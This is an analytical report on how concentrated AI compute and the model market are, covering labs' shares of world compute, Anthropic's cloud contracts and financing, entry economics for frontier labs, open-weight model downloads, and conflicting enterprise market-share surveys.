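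The 325 points are useful for judging how far the leading labs crowd out everyone else, but they are only part of a full index because they leave out the users of the other 62% of compute. Even if each of those users were as large as OpenAI, the full index would be only about 1,000. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists likely candidates for the remainder, including smaller language model developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems for recommendations, video, biology and robotics.

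The world total is uncertain. Epoch AI gets 16 million by assuming that chips start operating about three months after they are sold. If the delay were six months, about 12 million would have been operating, and the five labs would have used about half of them.

### How quickly the share could grow

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of operating compute at the end of 2025. Whether that share rises depends on how fast they grow compared with everyone else:

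share(t) = share(0) × (lab growth ÷ world growth)ᵗ

Here *t* is the number of years, and each growth figure is the factor by which compute grows in a year. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with a starting share of 20%, fourfold annual growth for the two labs and threefold growth for the world. The share then rises by a third each year, to 27% after one year, 36% after two and 47% after three. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 84% in five.

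The projection is sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Starting from 15%, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, the two labs would have 63% after five years. OpenAI's own plans imply slower growth. It has forecast capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power would grow 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. With the same efficiency gains, its compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year. If world compute still tripled each year, OpenAI's share would take more than six years to double.

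But world growth may also be slowing. At the past year's 2.6-fold rate, the doubling time would fall back below three years. Anthropic is increasing its spending on compute fourfold a year and OpenAI threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The projection must fail eventually, because it would take the two labs past 100% in the sixth year. Well before then, they would be using so much of the world's compute that they could grow only about as fast as chipmakers and data-centre builders expanded supply. Epoch AI estimates that continued fourfold growth would then require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, whereas the hyperscalers have recently raised theirs by about 70% a year. The projection would also fail if the labs' revenue stopped growing fast enough to pay for the chips, or if Google and Meta kept more of their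 compute for their own labs.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts faster consolidation in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026). *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* (许), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that he expects Anthropic and OpenAI to take about 30% of the capacity added worldwide in 2026, 40–50% in 2027 and 70–80% in 2028. The site's brief version, *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* (华尔街见闻), puts worldwide additions in those years at 30, 50 and 70 GW.

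On these numbers, the two labs would receive between 52% and 60% of the power capacity added over the three years. Their share of computing performance could be higher, since the forecast assumes new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. Epoch AI's illustration gives 47% at the same date.

The forecast is based on the argument that the two labs can outbid everyone else. By SemiAnalysis's figures, a megawatt of compute costs $10–15 million to provide, while Anthropic earns about $50 million from it. The labs can therefore pay two or three times the cost and still profit. This is a reasonable account of 2026, but it depends on the labs continuing to earn as much per chip. Anthropic's more recent results are less encouraging. Its compute costs rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third, according to *Anthropic,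 Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

### Anthropic's contracts

A lab that rents its compute depends on the terms of its leases. Anthropic disclosed many of its lease terms in its S-1, the registration statement a company files before offering shares to the public in the United States. It amended the filing twice in early November 2026. The table combines details from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

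| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
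| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The amounts for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are minimums that Anthropic owes even if it leaves the chips idle. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Anthropic also expects to pay $125–150 billion for additional Google TPUs between 2028 and 2031. Its table of commitments excludes this amount because it depends on delivery and pricing.

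SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic, by contrast, are short-term. The original agreement, whose terms Willison quoted, was for $1.25 billion a month. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the agreed price has since risen to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. The earliest date on which either company can give notice has moved from August 2026 to January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

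At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year. Its minimum spending commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year combined over their terms. Anthropic may well spend more than those minimums, but its largest compute bill could still be from SpaceX, a competitor that can take its capacity back in three months.

Anthropic's total commitments stood at $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total includes equipment leases, other infrastructure and arrangements that may never take effect. In the 2 November amendment, $213.8 billion was either open to cancellation or dependent on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or a site. Cape Fear Advisors notes that nearly all of that amount falls due after September 2027, months after SpaceX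 could withdraw its chips. Anthropic could therefore lose SpaceX's capacity before some of the replacements exist.

OpenAI's commitments are on a similar scale. *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) put them at about $750 billion in September. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That is more than its annualized revenue in August, which *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put at just over $40 billion.

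### Suppliers as investors and guarantors

Several of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions that include revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5 billion and may provide another $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches targets for compute capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. Anthropic may therefore pay some of Amazon's investment back to it as rent.

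These investments give Google and Amazon little formal control, and they have more leverage as suppliers and lenders than as shareholders. The shares bought in 2026 carry no voting rights, and the agreements limit Google to 14.99% of Anthropic and Amazon to 12%, although each investor can waive its own limit. Amazon has already reached its limit and holds $6.2 billion of older loans that could not convert into shares without exceeding it. It can recover that money by paying Anthropic less under some of their commercial agreements.

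Suppliers also help Anthropic borrow from others. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt, and the machines serve as collateral.

Broadcom guarantees much of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. The largest guaranteed portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. Part of this difference is because the guaranteed lenders are also first in line for repayment, so Broadcom's support saves at most about $660 million a year on the $24 billion.

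A similar scheme pays for the buildings. Developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion for five data centres, which a company called Fluidstack will lease and provide to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on labs' growth, because investors lent nearly $50 billion for a project that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. This lending is good evidence that labs can borrow with a supplier's backing, but weaker evidence that they can borrow alone, since Broadcom supports 87% of the debt for the TPUs.

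Conditions may also have tightened since Epoch AI wrote in August. In its November amendment, Anthropic warned that some suppliers depend on outside financing and might deliver late, charge more or fail to deliver. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies whose only revenue comes from AI data centres, though his company SpaceX competes with them.

The guarantees also affect who would control the chips after a default. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the TPU lease or have the machines sold. At the Lake Mariner data centre, Google could take over Fluidstack's lease, so capacity built for one frontier lab could end up with the owner of another.

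### When supply is short

When labs are short of compute, a company with spare chips can charge far more than the chips cost. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly chip rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for chips equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. Large buyers on long contracts were paying $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025. Even after a 30% rise, those prices would be less than half of what Google agreed to pay.

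Google is an unexpected customer, since it owns more AI compute than any other company. According to 许 in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, SemiAnalysis's analysts think Google left its own lab short by leasing out TPUs on long contracts with no right to reclaim them. SpaceX, by contrast, kept the right to take its chips back on 90 days' notice. If the analysts are right, a long lease can protect the customer in a shortage, even when the owner trains competing models and wants its chips back.

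Anthropic had not secured enough capacity in advance, so in the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute, at prices it described as significantly higher than those in its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss was also due to a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

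### When demand falls

In a slump, the minimum payments would strain the labs first. Anthropic's customers have made few comparable commitments. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has begun offering discounts to customers who accept fixed minimums.

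Anthropic could survive a short slump. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the $70.7 billion due over the following 12 months. It expects to incur a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, so its bills would average about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans around a pessimistic scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if growth disappoints. It would still need much higher revenue to meet those bills without drawing on its reserves or raising more money.

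SpaceX's short contracts would then be a disadvantage. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX's capacity first, because it is expensive and Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

Google and Amazon have stronger contracts, but those contracts are worth only what Anthropic can pay. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion, which is about 19% of all the cloud business that customers had promised Amazon by the end of September. If Anthropic could not pay, Google could lose rent, the value of its shares in Anthropic and money it had guaranteed to lenders, all at once. Both companies would have good reason to renegotiate before forcing Anthropic into default.

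## Why few organisations train frontier models

A frontier lab spends billions of dollars before a new model earns anything, and each request the model answers costs little by comparison. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that this cost structure, together with scarce compute, data and researchers, pushes the market towards a few labs. They do not think monopoly is inevitable, because the market for AI may grow as fast as the cost of competing in it.

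### Large costs before the first sale

Pre-training produces a general-purpose model from very large amounts of text and other data. It is the largest fixed cost, meaning a cost that stays the same however many people use the model. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular use and adds a smaller fixed cost each time. Only the cost of inference rises with the number of requests, so the average cost is:

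average cost per request = (fixed cost ÷ number of requests) + running cost per request

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and one cent per request to run. A lab that answers 10 billion requests spends an average of 11 cents on each, while a lab that answers 1 trillion spends 1.1 cents and can undercut the smaller one. Economists call this economies of scale.

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) reduces a supplier's decision to train a model to one condition:

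(price − running cost) × expected lifetime usage ≥ training cost

Price and running cost are measured per unit of usage, and usage in later years counts for less because the lab has to wait for the money. An organisation with few likely customers cannot meet the condition, however good its engineers are.

The same model can check code, plan a holiday and answer health questions, so a lab can recover its costs from many industries. Korinek and Vipra call this economies of scope. A company that trained a model only for lawyers would have to recover the whole cost from lawyers, and would usually do better to adapt an existing model.

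Economies of scale are weaker for AI models than for ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer, which takes extra compute every time. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) expects inference (running trained models) to become the main ongoing cost of AI.

### What training costs

Grogan collects estimates of what successive OpenAI models cost to train:

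| Model | Release | Estimated training cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | $43,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4–5 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $60–100 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | about $500 million |

The cost of training a model rose about 110-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4.5, roughly 2.7-fold a year. Estimates for frontier models in general are similar, at 2.4-fold a year in Grogan's sources and 3.1-fold in Korinek and Vipra's. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown faster than their cost, at four to five times a year according to Epoch AI, because chips now do more computation per dollar. In April 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected single training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026.

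A training run costs much less than competing at the frontier. Korinek and Vipra point out that estimates of training costs usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. OpenAI used most of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments. The $500 million for GPT-4.5 is about 3% of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. Part of that $16 billion paid for inference, but a new lab would still need far more than the price of one run.

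The final training run may also be a shrinking part of the work. According to Grogan, OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it got better results by training a smaller model more extensively after pre-training.

### Counting developers by training compute

The number of arithmetic operations in each training run also indicates who is near the frontier. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that took at least 10^25 operations to train, a threshold the EU also uses in its AI law. These models came from fewer than 33 developers, since some have trained several.

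The threshold soon becomes outdated. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year, it rises from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about a year and a half. As of May 2026, Epoch AI had little data on closed models released after early 2025, so the number of developers past 10^26 is uncertain.

Some strong models also fall below 10^25. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

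operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The Chinese lab DeepSeek built its V3 model with 37 billion active parameters, the weights the model uses for a given piece of text. Grogan's figures imply that it was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Together, these numbers put training at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek used V3 as the base for R1, which Grogan reports matched or exceeded OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. Counting developers above a compute threshold therefore shows who can afford very large runs, but it can miss capable competitors.

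### Data and researchers

Large technology companies hold search records, emails, photos and videos that a new lab cannot get. Publishers have also restricted what anyone can collect from the web. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software.

Grogan disagrees that data protects the leading labs, because they train mostly on public text that any team can process. This is a fair point about pre-training, but it becomes weaker as more sites restrict access to their text. Labs can also use models to generate training data. Korinek and Vipra describe this as replacing data with compute, which helps a lab only if it has compute to spare.

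Few researchers can build frontier models, and higher pay does not quickly produce more of them because the skills take years to acquire. These researchers tend to prefer labs with plenty of compute and strong colleagues. A new lab often has to hire them from leading labs and pay a premium.

Universities face the same competition for researchers. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, leaving fewer to teach the next generation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, where most frontier labs are based, has fallen 89% since 2017.

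Some developers have already given up their independence. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra believe rising investment requirements played an important role in all three deals.

### How a lead can grow

Revenue from a successful model helps pay for the next one. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which gave it the money to secure more compute. Google and Meta can draw on advertising profits. A new lab has to persuade investors to fund several years of work before it has comparable income.

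The leading lab can also use its best model to develop a better one, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. In late 2024, AI was writing more than a quarter of Google's new code. A lab can use a model internally before releasing it, so its own researchers benefit before competitors do. The leader's lead will grow only if better models speed up research faster than the remaining problems get harder. If that happens, Korinek and Vipra think one lab could eventually dominate the market.

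User data and habit also favour established labs, but more modestly. Conversations with users provide training data, but they are not the main source of improvement, and each additional batch may add less than the one before. If so, a lab that is behind gains more from new data than the leader does. Habit keeps users with a familiar product. Network effects, which helped social media companies dominate their markets, are weak here because one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins.

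Leads in frontier AI have not lasted so far. In a September 2023 draft, Korinek and Vipra described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of its competitors. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. xAI's rise is good evidence that a well-funded newcomer can catch up. The count of 16 labs is weaker evidence that the frontier is open, because the original GPT-4 was 20 months old by then and the ranking measured only which answers users preferred.

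### How many labs a market can support

A textbook model of entry describes the race between costs and market size more precisely. *Changing Industry Structure* (Duvall and Ford, 2001), a study of telecommunications, sets out the model, building on work by the economist John Sutton. Identical firms decide whether to pay a fixed cost *F* to enter a market. Those that enter compete as in the Cournot model, and customers spend a fixed total *S*, whatever the price.

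If *N* firms enter, each has revenue of *S*/*N*. Cournot competition leaves each firm a margin over running costs equal to 1/*N* of its revenue, so its profit before the fixed cost is *S*/*N*². Firms keep entering until that profit only just covers *F*:

S ÷ N² = F, and therefore N = √(S ÷ F)

With *S* at $100 billion and *F* at $4 billion, the market can support √25, or five, firms. Each has revenue of $20 billion and a 20% margin, which is exactly enough to cover its fixed cost. A sixth firm would cut each firm's profit before the fixed cost to about $2.8 billion, and all six would lose money.

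| Total spending (*S*) | Fixed cost per firm (*F*) | Number of firms | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $4 billion | 5 | 2,000 |
| $400 billion | $4 billion | 10 | 1,000 |
| $400 billion | $16 billion | 5 | 2,000 |
| $400 billion | $36 billion | 3 | 3,333 |

A market four times as large supports only twice as many firms if the fixed cost stays the same. If the fixed cost also quadruples, the number of firms does not rise, and if the fixed cost grows even more, some firms must leave. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits will grow faster.

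The $100 billion market size is realistic, because OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue slightly above that in the third quarter of 2026. The $4 billion figure for *F* is probably too low. If a third of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 went to research and training, *F* would be about $17 billion, and a $100 billion market would support only two labs. More than two are competing, which suggests that they expect a much larger market or can rely on a parent company's profits for now.

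### Where the simple model fails

The model treats *F* as given, but labs choose how much to spend on training, and they spend more when there is more to win. Polo (2016), in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, reviews models of this kind of competition. In one example, firms compete through advertising, and each firm's market share depends on its spending *A*:

share = A^γ ÷ (the sum of A^γ for all firms)

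The exponent γ measures how strongly customers respond. When γ is above 1, the number of firms cannot exceed γ ÷ (γ − 1), however large the market becomes. The limit is five firms if γ is 1.25 and three if it is 1.5. As the market grows, the firms put the extra income into outspending one another, which leaves no room for newcomers.

Polo notes that spending on research to improve a product can have similar effects. For AI, γ probably differs between customers. A software company may switch for a slightly better coding model, while someone who wants help with a short email may not notice the difference.

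The outcome also depends on how firms compete. If they sell identical products and undercut one another until the price equals the running cost, none can recover *F*. Duvall and Ford show that only one firm would then enter, so this is another way fiercer competition can raise concentration. Korinek and Vipra thought AI was close to such a price war in 2024, when many observers believed prices barely covered running costs.

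The Cournot version is more plausible when compute is scarce. Duvall and Ford note that firms can end up with the Cournot result if they must commit to a capacity before competing on price. A lab that leases chips years ahead is in a similar position. The result may not hold when firms have spare capacity, so a glut of data centres could bring back the price war.

Established labs have an advantage over newcomers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models an established developer that commits to a low price before a competitor decides whether to enter. A published API price or a long-term contract can make the commitment credible. The competitor stays out if it could not recover its entry cost at that price. The textbook model, in which all firms enter at once, leaves out this advantage.

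Total spending is not fixed, since better and cheaper AI models attract new uses. The economic model also assumes that every firm pays the full cost of entry, although a follower can often build on work that the leaders have paid for.

### Catching up at lower cost

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Grogan attributes the low cost to published techniques that other labs could also use. DeepSeek's V3 model, for instance, activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it with low-precision arithmetic, which needs less hardware. Grogan concludes that large-scale pre-training gives the leading labs no lasting protection from competitors, and compares R1's reported cost with the $5–10 billion that Amodei had predicted.

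That comparison overstates the case. DeepSeek matched an existing model, whereas Amodei was predicting the cost of new frontier models. Korinek and Vipra's warning about missing trial runs also applies to the $6 million figure. R1 is strong evidence that a follower can reproduce a known capability cheaply, but little evidence of what it costs to develop that capability first. In March 2026, Grogan also predicted that money would move away from the companies that train foundation models, but Anthropic's annualised revenue has more than doubled since then.

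Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They get some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without paying for it. In the entry model, distillation lowers *F* for followers only. It works best when followers can send the leading model many requests, so a leading lab can slow it by restricting access.

The extent of distillation is hard to measure. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found no rise in distillation's popularity among the open models people download, but it did find rapid growth in two training methods that often rely on a larger "teacher" model. Developers behind the frontier may therefore be learning from stronger models without calling it distillation.

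Open-weight models lower the cost of entry further. A company that starts from published weights pays only for fine-tuning and inference. It can sell a competing service without training a model from scratch, but it then depends on someone else to produce the next model.

Because the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months, a closed lab has little time to charge a premium. To recover $4 billion in four months, it would have to earn $1 billion a month above its running costs. With a year's lead, it would need a third of that each month. The lab can still charge some premium after an equivalent open model appears, because some customers are slow to switch.

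The lag also seems short for the amount of compute involved. If frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it grows about 1.6- to 1.7-fold in four months. A developer with equally efficient methods would therefore need about 60% of the leader's training compute to stay four months behind. Chinese organisations produce most of the leading open-weight reasoning models, according to Grogan, yet Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. They can rent more abroad, but much of their progress probably comes from efficient methods and learning from the leaders.

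Open models depend on companies willing to give away expensive work. Meta could afford to publish its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising. Korinek and Vipra add that Meta started late and that publishing was its only way to matter in the market. A developer that catches up has less reason to keep publishing.

### Who makes the open models people download

The download study by Longpre and colleagues records in detail who supplied open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, from June 2020 to August 2025. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, almost 98% of the total.

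Automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses, so the researchers counted only downloads of models less than a year old in their main comparisons. In some analyses, they also credited downloads of an adapted model to the developer of the original.

They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all shares are equal and 1 when one participant has everything. The HHI depends mostly on the largest shares, while the Gini reflects the whole distribution. Concentration fell substantially after 2022, most clearly in the HHI and the share of the ten largest participants, and began to rise again in 2025.

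The study's text gives a 2021 HHI of about 3,000 for countries and 6,000 for developers, converted to the usual 10,000-point scale, but its market shares fit the reverse order better. The United States had over 60% of downloads, while Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60%, which is too little for a developer HHI of 6,000.

In the year to August 2025, the ten most popular developers' shares of downloads imply an HHI, a measure of market concentration, of at least 460. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together accounted for 14% of downloads. China's share reached 17.1%, passing the United States' share of 15.8%. Most of the rest belonged to individuals and international online groups, whom the researchers did not assign to a country.

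These figures are better evidence of who distributes and adapts open models than of who can train a frontier one. The most popular developer in the final year, with 16.4% of downloads, was a community that repackages other developers' models. The downloaded models were also typically far smaller than frontier models. The median had 406 million parameters in 2025, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. Thousands of people can adapt an image generator at home even if few organisations can train the strongest models.

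Open models have also become harder to reproduce. Models with available training data accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Someone who has only the weights can run and modify a model but cannot repeat its training.

### Releases by developer and by country

Akimitsu's index for new models is about 490 by developer and over 5,500 by country. Most of the gap arises because grouping by country adds developers' shares together before they are squared. If twenty developers each have 5% of releases, the index by developer is 20 × 5², or 500. If ten of them are American and ten are Chinese, each country has 50%, and the index by country is 50² + 50², or 5,000.

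The rest of the gap arises because the developer index covers 2025, while the country index covers only part of 2026. The country index for 2025 is about 4,000, well above the 2,977 that Akimitsu reports for 2023, so releases did become more concentrated in the United States and China.

The index by country is more useful for judging how much a single government could affect, for example by restricting exports of models. The number of developers matters more to a customer choosing a supplier.

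## How the market for model access is divided

More companies sell access to models than develop them, because many resell or host models they did not train. Which companies can cut off a customer's access depends on how the customer buys it.

| Route | Example | Who can cut the customer off |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own API or subscription | Claude through Anthropic's API | the lab |
| A cloud company's platform | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | the cloud company, or the lab by withdrawing the model |
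| An application built on a model | the coding tool Cursor | the application company or its model supplier |
| A router | OpenRouter | the router, the lab or the host |
| A hosted open-weight model | Kimi from a hosting company | the host, but other hosts can offer the same model |
| An open-weight model on the customer's own chips | Llama in a company's data centre | no seller |

Labs withhold some closed models from ordinary customers altogether. Users of open-weight models depend much less on any one seller. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the number of companies running models for its customers rose from 78 to 131 in a year, and several of them often compete to serve the same model.

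Application companies are in a weaker position because the labs that supply their models also compete with them. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture capital firm's report on business spending, the labs' own coding tools grew from $1 billion to $24 billion a year, while other companies' coding tools grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. The labs' share of this market rose from about 22% to 71%. One way to avoid relying on a competitor is to build on an open-weight model. Cursor has done this with a Chinese model, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

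### Two investors, two leaders

The venture capital firms Menlo Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz disagree about who led the business market in 2025, and each has invested in the company it ranks first. Menlo Ventures' report *2025* (2025) puts Anthropic at 40% of business spending on model APIs, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. Andreessen Horowitz found that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models (Wang, Kahl and Xu, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, 2026).

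| | Menlo Ventures | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Investor in | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Respondents | 495 decision-makers at US companies | 100 executives at Global 2000 companies, in several regions |
| Size of company | large and small | revenue of at least $500 million |
| Startups | included | excluded |
| OpenAI's share | 27% | about 56% |

Menlo estimated spending from a survey rather than from bills. It asked respondents what share of their AI work ran on each model, weighted the answers by the size of each business and compared the results with published finances. Its "spending" shares are therefore partly usage shares. Menlo's mid-2025 report gave Anthropic 32% and stated that its shares measured usage, not spending (Menlo Ventures, 2025). Some of Anthropic's apparent rise from 32% to 40% may come from the change of measure.

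Andreessen Horowitz's sample is smaller and not random. Its respondents came from a database of executives at companies already using AI, and they reported their own spending. The survey also left out AI coding startups, which use Anthropic's models heavily. Menlo estimates that Anthropic had 54% of the coding market in 2025 and OpenAI had 21%.

The different samples could fully explain the disagreement only if large companies account for less than half of the market Menlo covers. If OpenAI had 56% of large companies' spending and no other customers, large companies would have to make up 48% of total spending (27 ÷ 56) for OpenAI's overall share to be 27%. If OpenAI had any other customers, large companies' share of the total would have to be even lower.

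Menlo's estimate of $12.5 billion for the entire API market is hard to reconcile with what large companies say they spend. Andreessen Horowitz's respondents spent about $7 million each on language models. If all 2,000 companies on the list did the same, they alone would spend $14 billion. The respondents probably spend more than the average company on the list, and many are outside the United States. But sampling probably explains only part of the difference, and at least one of the two estimates is likely far off.

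### Evidence from 2026

Menlo's next survey, of about 400 US decision-makers in September 2026, put Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%. But the executives in Andreessen Horowitz's survey had forecast 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google in 2026, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

Other sources disagree partly because they count different things. The payments company Ramp tracks what businesses buy through its cards and invoices. *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (方, 2026) reports that 43.5% of the businesses in Ramp's data were paying Anthropic and 39.7% OpenAI. These percentages count a business that spends $20 the same as one that spends $20 million. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) found that by December, spending was rising on Anthropic and falling on OpenAI.

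OpenAI has a clear lead over Anthropic as a platform for agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. Of 162 companies that named their main agent platform in an August survey, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). This result does not contradict Menlo's, because a company can run its agents on OpenAI's platform and still buy many of its tokens from Anthropic.

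The companies' revenues support Menlo's ranking for late 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and PitchBook (2026) puts businesses at about 80% of its sales, which gives about $54 billion a year from businesses. OpenAI's annualised revenue in August was just over $40 billion, including consumer subscriptions, so Anthropic would have been ahead even if all of OpenAI's revenue had come from businesses.

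Anthropic's accounting may overstate this lead. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts everything customers pay for Claude through Amazon, Microsoft and Google as revenue, including the share those companies keep. That share would have to equal about a quarter of Anthropic's business revenue to erase the $14 billion difference. Total revenue also doesn't show who led among large companies in 2025, which is what Andreessen Horowitz measured.

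Menlo's dollar totals are less convincing than its ranking. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports Menlo's estimate that businesses pay Anthropic, OpenAI and Google $122.7 billion a year. Subtracting $54 billion for Anthropic and at most $40 billion for OpenAI leaves at least $28 billion for Google, but Menlo gives Google only 9% of API spending. Google's business applications and Anthropic's growth during the quarter could explain some of this mismatch.

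Estimates also vary widely with the definitions used. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* found that four widely cited figures for 2025 differed by a factor of 40. Menlo first put 2025 business spending at $37 billion and later at $33 billion, a difference that matches the $4 billion it had originally included for training infrastructure.

### A steady index in a changing market

Menlo's shares show that a market can change a lot while its concentration index stays the same. The last two rows of the table split the sum of squared shares into C² ÷ 3, which is what three equal firms with a combined share *C* would score, and the amount added by inequality among the firms.

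| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% | 55% |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 31% | 12% | 5% |
| Three firms' combined share | 69% | 88% | 95% |
| Sum of the three squares | 2,693 | 2,770 | 4,067 |
| Score if the three were equal | 1,587 | 2,581 | 3,008 |
| Added by inequality | 1,106 | 189 | 1,059 |

Between 2023 and 2025, the three firms took 19 percentage points of market share from everyone else, which added 994 points to the index. Their shares also became much more equal, which removed 917 points. The net rise was only 77 points, even though OpenAI lost nearly half its share and Anthropic overtook it.

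The sum leaves out the smaller firms, so the full index may even have fallen. Those firms could have added at most 961 points in 2023, if a single company had held the remaining 31%, and at most 144 in 2025.

The top three firms competed strongly with one another in those years, while firms outside the group lost market share. A customer could use the competition among three sizeable suppliers to bargain, but a new lab faced a market in which all the firms outside the top three together held only 12%. The index could be the same for a market in which a single leader keeps half the sales year after year.

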